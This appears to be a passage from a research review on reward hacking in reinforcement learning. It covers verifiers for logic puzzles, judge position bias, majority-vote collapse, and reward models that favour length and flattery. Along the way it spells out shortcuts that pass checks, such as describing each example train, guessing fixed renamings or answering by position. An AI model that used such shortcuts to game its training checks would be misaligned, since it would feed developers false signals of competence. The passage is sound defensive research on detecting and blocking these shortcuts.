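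The first run shows that training with a verifier that accepts lists of names can teach a model to write them. This helps explain the Olmo-3 models with no shortcuts, since RLVR will not reinforce a list of names unless some training task rewards one. The near-zero gap in the second run is less surprising, because answers that passed only the extensional check received no reward. The experiment covers one type of puzzle, one model size and one run per verifier, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether larger models would behave similarly.

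It's also unclear whether the stricter check made the model better at finding rules, because Helff and colleagues report no test accuracy for either trained copy. A policy that stopped listing names and wrote wrong rules instead would also have a gap of zero. Comparing the two copies on new tasks under the isomorphic check would settle the question.

SLR-Homes, a set of 500 similar puzzles about houses, would be a good addition to that comparison. *SLR* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the hidden rules of puzzles about trains raised its accuracy on SLR-Homes from 10.3% to 42.3%, so this training can improve rule-finding outside the train puzzles. *SLR* also describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which went from solving no tasks to solving 84% of the basic tier and 27% of the easy tier. That run stopped at level 7 of 20 because the reward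 collapsed, and it had no second verifier for comparison.

The stricter check is likely to be least informative on the hardest tasks. GPT-5 nano finds a genuine rule 3% of the time in the hard tier. If a model with that success rate were trained using GRPO with eight answers per prompt, at least 78% of the groups would contain no correct answer and would give no signal once the check stops rewarding the shortcut. Starting with easier tasks would help, as would partial credit that starts above one half.

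### Shortcuts that survive renaming

Answers that depend on the old names fail the check on the renamed task. At least three other kinds of shortcut can still pass, and they would not add to the hacking gap because they earn the same reward under both checks.

The most serious shortcut is to describe each eastbound train by its attributes. Suppose the two-train example also gave the length and wall of each car. The model could write "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with a full wall", which lists every attribute given for train0. In a larger task, it could write one such description for every eastbound train and join them with "or". This rule passes under any renaming because attributes keep their names. It works on every task the generator can produce, provided that each description is complete, including the number of cars. The hidden rule depends only on attributes, so it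 could not have given different labels to two trains with identical descriptions.

Such an answer is long, but writing it takes no reasoning. The hardest tasks have 16 eastbound trains, each with at least five cars and about 11 attributes per car, so describing them all in full would take around 900 conditions. The model could usually use far fewer by identifying each train by the colour, roof and load of its first car. With 5 colours, 5 kinds of roof and 7 kinds of load (counting "none" for the last two), there are 175 combinations. If these were all equally likely, a given combination would match none of the 16 westbound trains about 91% of the time, and adding another attribute would fix most of the exceptions. The whole answer would need about 64 conditions, four for each train including the one that picks out the first car, compared with five in the hidden rule.

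Another shortcut becomes possible if the renaming is fixed. For the two trains above, the answer

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(t1).`

passes both checks. On the original trains the name t1 refers to nothing, and on the renamed trains train0 refers to nothing. The policy never sees the new names, so it would have to guess them, but a regular naming scheme makes that easier. AIML-TUDA gives the example of train0 becoming iso_t0. A policy that hit on this pattern once would earn a high advantage for it, and the same trick would then work on every task. The risk is real if the verifier reuses stored copies. AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, an online demonstration of the method, takes both checking programs from fields in the dataset, which suggests one fixed renaming per task.

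An answer can also refer to trains by their position. Prolog can collect all the trains in the order the facts list them, so a model could write "the first, third and fourth trains are eastbound" without using any names. If the renamed copy keeps the facts in their original order, this answer still passes.

### Fresh names, short rules and new trains

The last two shortcuts are easy to block. The verifier can draw new random names and shuffle the facts each time it checks an answer. The names should be new strings, because randomly reordering the old ones sometimes lets a list of names pass. With one eastbound and one westbound train, a random reordering leaves the names unchanged half the time. With three of each, the eastbound trains keep the same set of names once in 20 times.

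Fresh names don't rule out answers that describe the trains, so the designer needs another check. The prompt already asks for a short rule, and one option is to enforce that request. The generator knows how many conditions the hidden rule has, so the verifier could reject any answer with more than twice that number. A fixed limit would work less well. For example, a limit of ten conditions would reject the 64-condition answer but still allow a description of the single eastbound train in the easiest tasks.

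The verifier also needs a length measure that is hard to cheat. In Prolog, a model can list hundreds of attribute values and then write one condition that checks whether a train is in the list. Counting every symbol in the answer would catch this. The length limit also has to pass the solution test, since two correct rules can differ in length.

The other option is to test the answer on trains the model has not seen. The generator can draw as many as the designer wants and label them with the hidden rule. The 16 short descriptions would match a new train only about 9% of the time, so they would mislabel most new eastbound trains.

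This demand can also reject good answers, because the examples may not determine the rule. In the two-train example, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit, but they classify a new train with one red car and one blue car differently, and nothing in the prompt shows which is right. More examples reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 1,000 alternative rules each misclassified a tenth of all trains, about 34 of them would still fit 32 random examples on average. The designer could list all the short rules that fit the examples in the prompt, and test only on new trains that those rules all classify the same way.

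The table shows how the strategies fare on a task with many trains.

| Answer | Original trains | Fixed renaming | Fresh names, shuffled facts | New trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine rule | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the examples determine the rule |
| List of the original names | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| List of both sets of names | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| List of positions | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
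| Description of each eastbound train | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A designer who can generate and label new trains gains little more from renaming, because the new trains already have new names. When the examples are fixed and nobody knows the true rule, as with a set of real observations, a length limit is the main protection against descriptions of the examples.

### From logical rules to ordinary code

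The same method works for programs other than Prolog rules. It uses metamorphic relations, the links between outputs that metamorphic testing checks. In the sorting task, shuffling the input caught a table of memorised answers but not a function that always returns an empty list, so the relation has to be combined with a test of correctness.

One known answer is sometimes enough to rule out wrong programs that satisfy a relation. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the factorial function as an example. If a program returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this for every n, but adding the known value 0! = 1 rules it out. This value and the relation together determine every later factorial, since each follows from the one before. Shuffling is a weaker relation, because a known answer for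 one list determines the answers only for other orderings of that list.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of relation. Suppose a program stores the answers to the three lists in the visible tests and returns an empty list for anything else. If the verifier draws a new random list and shuffles it, the program returns an empty list both times and passes. If the verifier instead shuffles one of the three test lists, the program returns the right answer for the original order and an empty list for the new one, so it fails. Fresh inputs are therefore the weaker test here. An invariance check should start from inputs whose correct outputs the verifier knows, and the reward should require the right answer on both versions.

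Randomly reordering the inputs makes better use of a small test suite. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only visible tests can reward code that doesn't implement the intended function. A list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same sorted output. If the verifier picks one at random for each check, a program can't store them all, but one that uses the largest number to look up a stored answer would still pass.

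Relations for code need the solution test, like any other symmetry. Suppose the task is to sort people by age, and two of them are 30. Many correct sorting programs keep tied entries in their input order, so shuffling the input can change the output. The verifier should compare only the ages, or use inputs without ties. Adding decimals in a different order can change the last digits through rounding, so a check on a sum needs a small tolerance.

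There is little evidence yet on using such relations as the reward for writing ordinary code. The Olmo-3 experiment is the closest case, since its verifier ran each logical rule on related inputs during training. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists rewards for test generation and fuzzing (running programs on many unusual inputs to find faults) that are based on execution results, on how much of the code the inputs reach, and on learned preferences. A metamorphic relation could supply an execution-based reward, because the verifier has to run the program to check the relation.

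*LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) applies relations to code without training on them. It rewrites the description of a programming task into several equivalent versions, gives each to a model, and reports that models solve more tasks this way than from the original description alone. This is evidence that wording affects the result, but the experiment scored the programs with ordinary tests, so it doesn't show whether a relation would stop a policy from learning a shortcut.

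A direct test would follow the Olmo-3 design. One copy of a model would train on visible tests alone, and another on the same tests plus shuffled or otherwise transformed versions of their inputs. Comparing both copies on hidden tests that neither had trained on would show whether the second copy writes more correct programs, which the hacking gap alone cannot show. Tools that generate metamorphic tests automatically, such as *MR-Coupler* (2026), could make the transformed versions easier to produce, but the generated relations would still have to pass the solution test.

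## Rewarding consistent answers across versions of a task

A verifier can apply a logical rule to a renamed copy of the task, but it can't reuse a verdict such as "the first response is better" when the two responses are swapped. The verdict would then refer to the wrong response. The model therefore has to answer again after the swap, and a paired reward depends on both answers.

The main example is a judge, a language model that reads a question and two responses and picks the better one. A common shortcut is position bias, favouring a response because it comes first or second. When the responses swap places, a correct verdict of A becomes B.

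### Four judges scored by hand

Suppose the better response appears first in half of the pairs and is the longer one in 65% of them. The table shows the average reward of four judges under three rules.

| Judge | One order only | Mean of both orders | Both orders must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ignores order, right on 60% of pairs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
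| Always picks the longer response | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first judge is right in exactly one of the two orders for every pair, so averaging its reward over the two orders still gives 0.5. Requiring both verdicts to be right reduces its reward to 0. The third judge receives 0.6 under every rule, so the stricter rule raises its lead over the first judge from 0.1 to 0.6.

The fourth judge picks the longer response, so swapping the order does not change its choice. On this data it receives more reward than the third judge under all three rules, so training would favour it. Detecting its length bias requires a change that alters the length of the responses.

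### Mean, minimum and both-correct rules

Let p₁ be the probability that the judge is right when the better response comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. If the judge answers the two orders independently, the expected rewards for a pair are

mean rule: (p₁ + p₂) / 2

both-correct rule: p₁ × p₂.

A third rule takes the minimum of the two rewards. This is the same as the both-correct rule when each reward is 0 or 1, but the two rules can differ when the verifier gives partial credit. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is 0.65 and the minimum is 0.4, while a both-correct rule with a pass mark of 0.5 gives 0.

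All three rules give full reward only to a judge that is always right in both orders, so they differ in how they rank imperfect judges. For a judge with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, adding 0.1 to either probability raises the reward by 0.05 under the mean rule. Under the both-correct rule, adding 0.1 to p₂ raises the reward by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to p₁ raises it by only 0.03, so training puts more weight on the order the judge handles badly. The both-correct rule also rewards evening out the two probabilities. Moving them to 0.7 and 0.5 raises their product from 0.27 to 0.35, even though the judge's average accuracy stays at 0.6.

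The stricter rule can reduce the training signal. A strongly biased judge is rarely right in both orders, so many groups contain only rewards of 0 and provide no signal for GRPO. Suppose p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, and the trainer samples eight pairs of verdicts. Under the both-correct rule, all eight pairs earn 0 about 47% of the time. If each pair earns the mean of its two verdicts, all eight rewards are equal about 20% of the time. If the trainer rewards the 16 verdicts separately and compares them in one group, the rewards are almost never all equal.

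Each added version requires more sampling and makes a fully correct set less likely. A model that has an independent 80% chance of being right on each of five rewordings is right on all five only 33% of the time. A designer could start with the mean rule and switch to the stricter one when most groups contain at least one fully correct set.

### J1: paying only for two correct verdicts

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta used GRPO to train judges on 22,000 pairs of responses. They built each pair so that the better response was known. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response reached a wrong final answer.

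The table compares several ways to reduce position bias in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tested on two sets of response pairs, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. A flip means the judge's choice changed when the responses swapped places. All figures are percentages.

| Training | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
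| None | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| One random order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both orders, each verdict rewarded separately | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

The both-correct rule improved consistency on both sets but hardly changed how often the judge was right. On PPE Correctness, average accuracy over the two orders was 58.8% with separate rewards and 58.3% with the both-correct rule. These averages and the table imply that the share of pairs the judge got right in only one order fell from about 39% to 29%. The added consistent answers were wrong at least as often as they were right, since pairs right in both orders rose by about 5 points and pairs wrong in both rose by about 6. On JudgeBench, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, which is only about four of the set's 350 pairs.

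A developer who uses the judge as a reward can ask for a verdict in both orders and discard pairs where the verdict flips, but this check misses pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders. If those errors correlate with a feature such as length, a policy can learn to produce that feature.

The both-correct rule was used only in this comparison. The main J1 judges, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained on both orders, with each verdict rewarded separately. The larger judge still flipped its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs when the order was swapped.

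Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each response alone, from 0 to 10, so the order of the responses can't affect its scores. The reward was 1 if the better response got the higher score. This 8-billion-parameter judge ranked 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%. If ties were broken by coin toss, it would be right on about 58.5% of pairs, almost the same as the judge trained with the both-correct rule. So on this set, removing position from the input made the verdicts far more stable but didn't make the judge better at identifying the better response. On JudgeBench, the same calculation puts the judge that scores responses separately about 3 points ahead.

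### J4R: putting both orders in one group

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, left the reward for each verdict alone and changed which verdicts GRPO compares. Their method samples 32 verdicts on a pair, 16 in each order, and rewards each one for being right, with a small adjustment for its format. The advantage of a verdict is then the sum of two terms:

- its standardized reward within its own order, as in ordinary GRPO;
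- its standardized reward among all 32 verdicts.

The second term matters when the judge always picks the first response. All 16 verdicts are then right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other, so the rewards within each order are equal and give no signal. When the two orders are pooled, the right verdicts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. This signal could not improve a judge that responded only to position, because half the group would push it towards the first response and the other half would push it away equally hard. But if the judge's reasoning depends even partly on content, training can strengthen that part.

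The comparison started from CompassJudger-7B, a 7-billion-parameter judge, and used about 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics and reading problems. The table gives results as percentages on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the team built. "Right" means that the judge was right in both orders, and "same choice" means that it picked the same response in both.

| Training | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: same choice | ReasoningJudgeBench: right | ReasoningJudgeBench: same choice |
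|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.14 | 68.86 | 37.69 | 68.58 |
| One order per pair, A and B correct equally often | 52.00 | 73.43 | 41.34 | 75.52 |
| Both orders as separate examples, groups of 16 | 51.14 | 76.00 | 38.84 | 71.61 |
| Both orders as separate examples, groups of 32 | 51.71 | 77.71 | 42.01 | 77.95 |
| Pooled term only | 49.14 | 69.43 | 37.96 | 68.58 |
| Both terms | 56.86 | 81.14 | 45.04 | 80.51 |

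The fairest comparison is with separate groups of 16, which use the same number of verdicts in each order and lack only the pooled term. Adding the pooled term raised accuracy by about 6 points on both sets. Separate groups of 32 took twice the training time and still did worse than the version with the pooled term.

Training with the pooled term alone barely changed the judge's performance. To explain this, Xu and colleagues work through a group in which the judge does well in one order and badly in the other. In a simpler version of their example, the judge gets 12 of 16 verdicts right in the first order and 4 of 16 in the second. The pooled term gives every right verdict an advantage of +1, while the per-order term gives right verdicts +0.58 in the first order and +1.73 in the second, where they are rarer. Without the per-order term, training doesn't give these rare successes the extra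 weight they need. This would explain slow learning better than a near absence of learning, since the pooled term still gives right verdicts a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage.

The method needs large groups of verdicts. With 16 verdicts, eight in each order, accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was 40.93%, slightly below the result for 32 verdicts in a single order. Going from 32 to 64 verdicts brought no further gain. J1 and J4R used different models and data, so we can't tell from their figures whether the both-correct rule or the pooled group works better.

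### MJ1: reusing the judge's reasoning

Generating a second full answer takes a lot of compute when the judge reasons at length. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reduces that compute for a judge that compares responses containing images. The judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against its descriptions, evaluates the responses and scores them. To build the swapped copy, the trainer exchanges the two responses and swaps every reference to A and B in the first three stages of the reasoning. The judge then writes only a new evaluation and new scores. Each group holds 32 answers and 32 swapped copies.

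Reusing the image descriptions after the swap means the check can detect position bias only in the last two stages. If the judge describes the first response's image more generously than the second's, the generous description stays with that response when the order changes. The judge can still prefer that response, so the swap doesn't reveal the bias.

The reward gives up to 0.2 for format, 1 for a correct preference, and 1 if the preference reverses in the swapped copy. If the last part requires only a reversal, as the description suggests, a judge earns as much for a wrong preference that reverses as for a correct one that doesn't. This is weaker than J1's rule, and it rewards a judge for consistency even if it always picks the longer response.

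Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the judge picked response A about twice as often as B in each training batch, although each was correct equally often. Afterwards, it picked them about equally often. A judge choosing at random would do the same, so this result doesn't show that individual verdicts became consistent.

The trained judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 comparisons, against 58.5% for the model it started from. No experiment trained the judge without the consistency reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that reward. The ablations tested the untrained model, and asking it to follow the staged reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 points on visual reasoning. In another test, preferences reversed most reliably with the right images, less so with a blank image and least with images from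 other tasks. This suggests that the consistency score depends partly on whether the reasoning fits the images. But Kumar and colleagues accept that a judge could learn "consistency theater", giving coherent reasoning and reversing its preferences correctly without using the images.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, looked for consistency between two forms of the same task: scoring each response alone and comparing the two directly. Their judge's results on the two forms agreed in 65.52% of cases, compared with 60.59% for the model it started from. Despite its name, their consistency reward compares each output with a known label or score. This avoids rewarding agreement on a wrong answer, but the experiment therefore can't show what a reward for agreement adds. The consistency figures also don't separate the effect of the GRPO stage from that of the two training stages before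 it.

### Rewording the question

Outside judging, the most obvious way to vary a task is to reword the prompt. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images using one instruction template, then tested them on up to 15 templates with the same meaning. A model that always uses the training template's answer format earns the same full reward as one that follows whatever format the prompt requests, until the template changes.

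They compared three kinds of training. Ordinary GRPO used one template, and multi-template GRPO drew from five. Their own method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), used the same five templates and added three things:

- a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the requested format and −1 for a missing or badly formatted one, plus a small bonus for meaning;
- small changes to the prompt's internal representation, chosen to lower the reward;
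- a penalty if those changes alter the model's predictions.

The table averages accuracy over seven test sets of exam, medical and document questions, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training template | Reworded | Qwen3-VL-8B, training template | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 49.9 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| GRPO | 52.2 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Multi-template GRPO | 51.5 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 56.1 |
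| PIRL | 52.8 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 57.8 |

Rewording eliminated the older model's entire average gain from GRPO, though the drop varied by dataset. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 41.4%, below the untrained model's 42.4% on the same rewordings. Multi-template training reduced the older model's average drop from 2.9 points to 1.1 but made little difference for the newer model.

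PIRL had the smallest drops, but the reason is unclear. Tang and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the change in accuracy after rewording on three exam sets. GRPO lost 2.3 points, full PIRL gained 0.6, and PIRL without the changes to the internal representation stayed level. In the main results, multi-template GRPO lost an average of 0.6 points on the same sets. They treat differences under 1.5 points as inconclusive and acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that either the new reward or the altered representations are needed beyond multiple templates.

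Multi-template GRPO applies the mean rule above over the course of training, because each template appears in turn and each answer earns its own reward. PIRL aims at the minimum rule, since its stated objective is the reward on the worst rewording of each question. Finding that rewording among real sentences would take many samples, so PIRL instead searches nearby internal representations, which may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

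A second test used a harsher edit, turning multiple-choice questions from MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, into open-ended questions. Scores fell from around 70% to between 20% and 25% for every model, including the untrained ones. Removing the options makes a question harder, so most of this drop is not evidence that the models rely on wording.

### Rewarding answers that should change

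Rewording leaves the right answer the same. *NormWorlds-CF* mixes edits that should change the answer with edits that should not. Zhang (2026), in *NormWorlds-CF*, generates small systems of rules and uses a program to work out what they imply. In one, apprentices may not enter an archive, people on an emergency rescue may, and the second rule overrides the first. Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue, so she may enter. The generator then makes four edited versions:

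- it reorders the facts and rules, which changes nothing;
- it adds an irrelevant fact or rule, which also changes nothing;
- it edits a fact that the answer depends on, such as removing the emergency, so that Alice may no longer enter;
- it edits the priority between the rules, such as removing it, which leaves the conflict unresolved.

Within a single prompt, the model compares the original with one edited version and fills in a record of the type of edit and any changes to the answer, the supporting facts and rules, the status of each argument, and the conflicts between arguments.

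Zhang compared three rewards. The answer-only reward checks whether the record gives the right change in the answer. The sparse reward is given mainly for a record that is right in every field. The third, metamorphic-relation GRPO (MR-GRPO), gives partial credit for reporting no change when the edit is irrelevant, and for reporting the right kinds of change when the edit is relevant. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B in percent, averaged over three training runs.

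| Measure | Sparse | Answer-only | MR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells real changes from irrelevant edits | 79.0 | 70.3 | 78.1 |
| Gets the change in the answer right | 61.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Gets all changes exactly right | 43.1 | 43.5 | 44.3 |
| Training groups with equal rewards | 44.2 | 31.7 | 10.8 |

The answer-only reward taught the model a new shortcut, which was to report a real change far more often, whether or not there was one, so it did better on real changes but worse on irrelevant edits. The sparse reward avoided this but gave no signal in 44% of groups, because a record with one mistake usually earned no more than a record with several. MR-GRPO kept most of the benefits of both rewards, though its effect on completely correct records was only about 1 point.

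The results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, are weak. It distinguished real changes from irrelevant edits in 37.5% of cases with MR-GRPO and 29.2% with the sparse reward. Both scores are below the 50% it would have got by always reporting a real change, since half of the test edits were irrelevant. On kinds of rule system absent from training, it identified the type of edit 25.8% of the time with either reward, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four types. Zhang describes transfer to new kinds of rule system as an open problem.

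### Agreement without a known answer

All the rewards so far rely on known answers. Without known answers, a designer can still reward a model for giving consistent answers across versions of a task, but the choice of versions then matters more. If the versions swap the order of two responses, a judge that always picks the first one gets no reward, but a judge that always picks the longer one still gets full reward. If the versions only reword the task, even a model that always gives the same answer gets full reward.

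Majority voting has the same weakness, as the collapse in the science run described earlier shows. Rahman and colleagues found that by step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It received a reward of 1.0 because all the sampled answers agreed.

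Such rewards rely on a majority being right more often than a single answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) bases its training loop on this idea. If a model is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time. But if the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so most updates reinforce the mistake. The mistake then becomes more common and more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. These harder problems are also where developers most need to train without known answers.

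*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the analysis to rewards based on a model's confidence, which also need no reference answers. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method. The method affected when performance collapsed, but the timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

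Voting across reworded questions is the closest of these methods to a symmetry check. In the version that He and colleagues describe, the model answers both the original question and a rephrased one several times. An answer earns one point for matching the majority on the original and another for matching the majority on the rephrased question, so a mistake that depends on the wording loses a point. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems. Accuracy declined sharply with plain majority voting but stayed stable on both versions of the questions with voting across rewordings. This is evidence that adding the rephrased version helps. But a misconception that leads to the same answer under both wordings still earns both points, as does answering 0 to everything, so the method may only delay a collapse.

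Other remedies try to detect unreliable votes. *RESTRAIN* (2025) penalizes all the answers when the largest group of matching answers is too small. This protects against weak majorities but not against a large majority that is wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers, so agreement does not independently guarantee correctness.

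*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can track verified ones despite many wrong votes, depending mainly on whether the errors across a batch of problems have a shared component. Unrelated mistakes on different problems should largely cancel out, but a spurious strategy pushes the model in the same direction on every problem where it works.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes how to predict, before training, which questions the model could still end up answering either correctly or incorrectly. A developer can also track accuracy during training on a small set of problems with known answers. They can't detect a collapse from the training reward, because it is highest when every answer is the same.

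## Counterfactual edits for learned reward models

Open-ended requests, such as explaining a diagnosis or drafting a letter, usually have no reference answer to check against, so developers use a reward model trained on people's preferences. The policy can then learn the reward model's shortcuts. When the reward model scores each response alone, these shortcuts depend on properties of the response itself, such as its length, tone or agreement with the user, so swapping the order of two responses can't reveal them. Revealing them requires a counterfactual edit, which is a copy of a response with one attribute changed and the rest meant to stay fixed.

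### How reward models learn to favour length and flattery

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference between the scores is the margin. Training minimizes the average of

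−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the person chose. A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 and a margin of 2 gives 0.13. The loss is the same however the model arrives at the margin. If the chosen response is both longer and more accurate, a model that adds two points for length does as well as one that adds two points for accuracy.

Length predicts people's choices partly because longer responses often contain more useful information. People's biases also affect the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would reproduce both patterns.

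A small bias in the comparisons can become a large one in the policy. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score flattery log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best trades reward against drift from a reference model:

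π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting. With β = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of about 58. A reference model that flatters 10% of the time becomes a policy that flatters 87% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence of amplification is observational, so it is often unclear how much comes from the reward and how much from the training algorithm.

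Existing reward models favour agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the user suggests an answer. Each model switched to the user's wrong answer on between 25% and 87% of the questions it had ranked correctly. Deleting the direction in each model's internal representation that separates agreement from disagreement lowered this rate for four models but raised it from 76% to 89% for the fifth.

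### Edits that should and should not change the score

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method from Google DeepMind that adds two kinds of pairs to the preference data. In the first kind, an edit makes an answer better or worse, so the score must change. In the second, the two answers differ only in irrelevant ways, so their scores must be equal. To make the edits, a language model first identifies the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or completeness, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time.

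The table shows how the method could use the prompt "Why does bread rise?" with two original answers, "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps" and "Because of the yeast".

| Prompt | First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does bread rise? | Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. | Yeast gives off oxygen, which the dough traps. | First is better |
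| Why does bread rise? | Because of the yeast, which gives off gas that the dough traps. | Because of the yeast. | First is better |
| How do I renew a passport? | Because of the yeast, which gives off gas that the dough traps. | Because of the yeast. | Tie |

The first row changes accuracy and keeps the length almost the same. The second improves completeness but also makes the answer longer, so by itself it could teach the model to reward length. The third row pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question about a passport. Neither answer helps with that question, so the longer one should not score higher.

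The quality pairs use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie with margin m, the loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at m = 2. Like other invariance checks, the ties would accept a constant score, so the method needs the quality pairs as well.

The ties do not fully rule out a preference for length, because a model could learn to score all off-topic responses alike and still favour the longer of two on-topic ones. Only pairs in which the better response is not the longer one, as in the first row, penalise that strategy.

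Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. For models built on Gemma-2-9B that took both responses as input, accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning. When the models scored each response alone, Crome led RRM by only 2 points overall and was 3 points worse on the hard chat questions. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording and added clutter in reWordBench, which tests whether rankings survive such changes.

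### Weighting examples by their sensitivity to edits

DynaCF uses edits to decide how much the reward model should learn from each original pair. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit only the chosen response. Fixed rules strip its formatting, shorten it, neutralize its tone or remove repetition. During training, the current reward model scores the edited copies, and the method computes

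sensitivity = average change in the margin + μ × share of copies that now lose to the rejected response

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity),

where μ sets the penalty for a lost comparison. The weight multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose a chosen response wins by 0.8. If two edited copies win by 0.6 and 0.5, the average change is 0.25 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.75. If the copies instead have margins of 0.1 and −0.2, the average change is 0.85 and one copy loses, so the weight falls to 0.15 or lower. The model then learns little from a pair whose outcome depended on presentation. One weakness of this formula is that it uses raw margins, so doubling all the scores would double the changes and lower the weights without changing how the responses rank.

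On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs designed to expose style bias, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more polished style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. The model no longer preferred the wrong responses on these pairs, but it did no better than chance at picking the right ones. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the hard pairs, while its overall score on RewardBench 2 barely changed (67.9% to 68.0%).

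Computing the sensitivity scores once before training gave 66.4% on RM-Bench, worse than using no weights, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the scores were meant to detect. Recomputing them throughout training added about 12% overhead.

### Penalizing a cue without editing the text

Some edits are hard to make. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of shortening a response from length 100 to length 50 while keeping it otherwise identical. Its method, causal reward modelling, instead sorts unedited responses into bins by length and adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss that grows with the difference between the bins' reward distributions. The penalty measures this difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between two bins' average values for any function in a chosen family.

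Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. For example, a reward could add a point for long answers and subtract one for short answers on science questions, and do the reverse on history questions. If both subjects were equally common among long answers and among short ones, the two groups would have the same reward distribution, yet changing an answer's length would always change its score.

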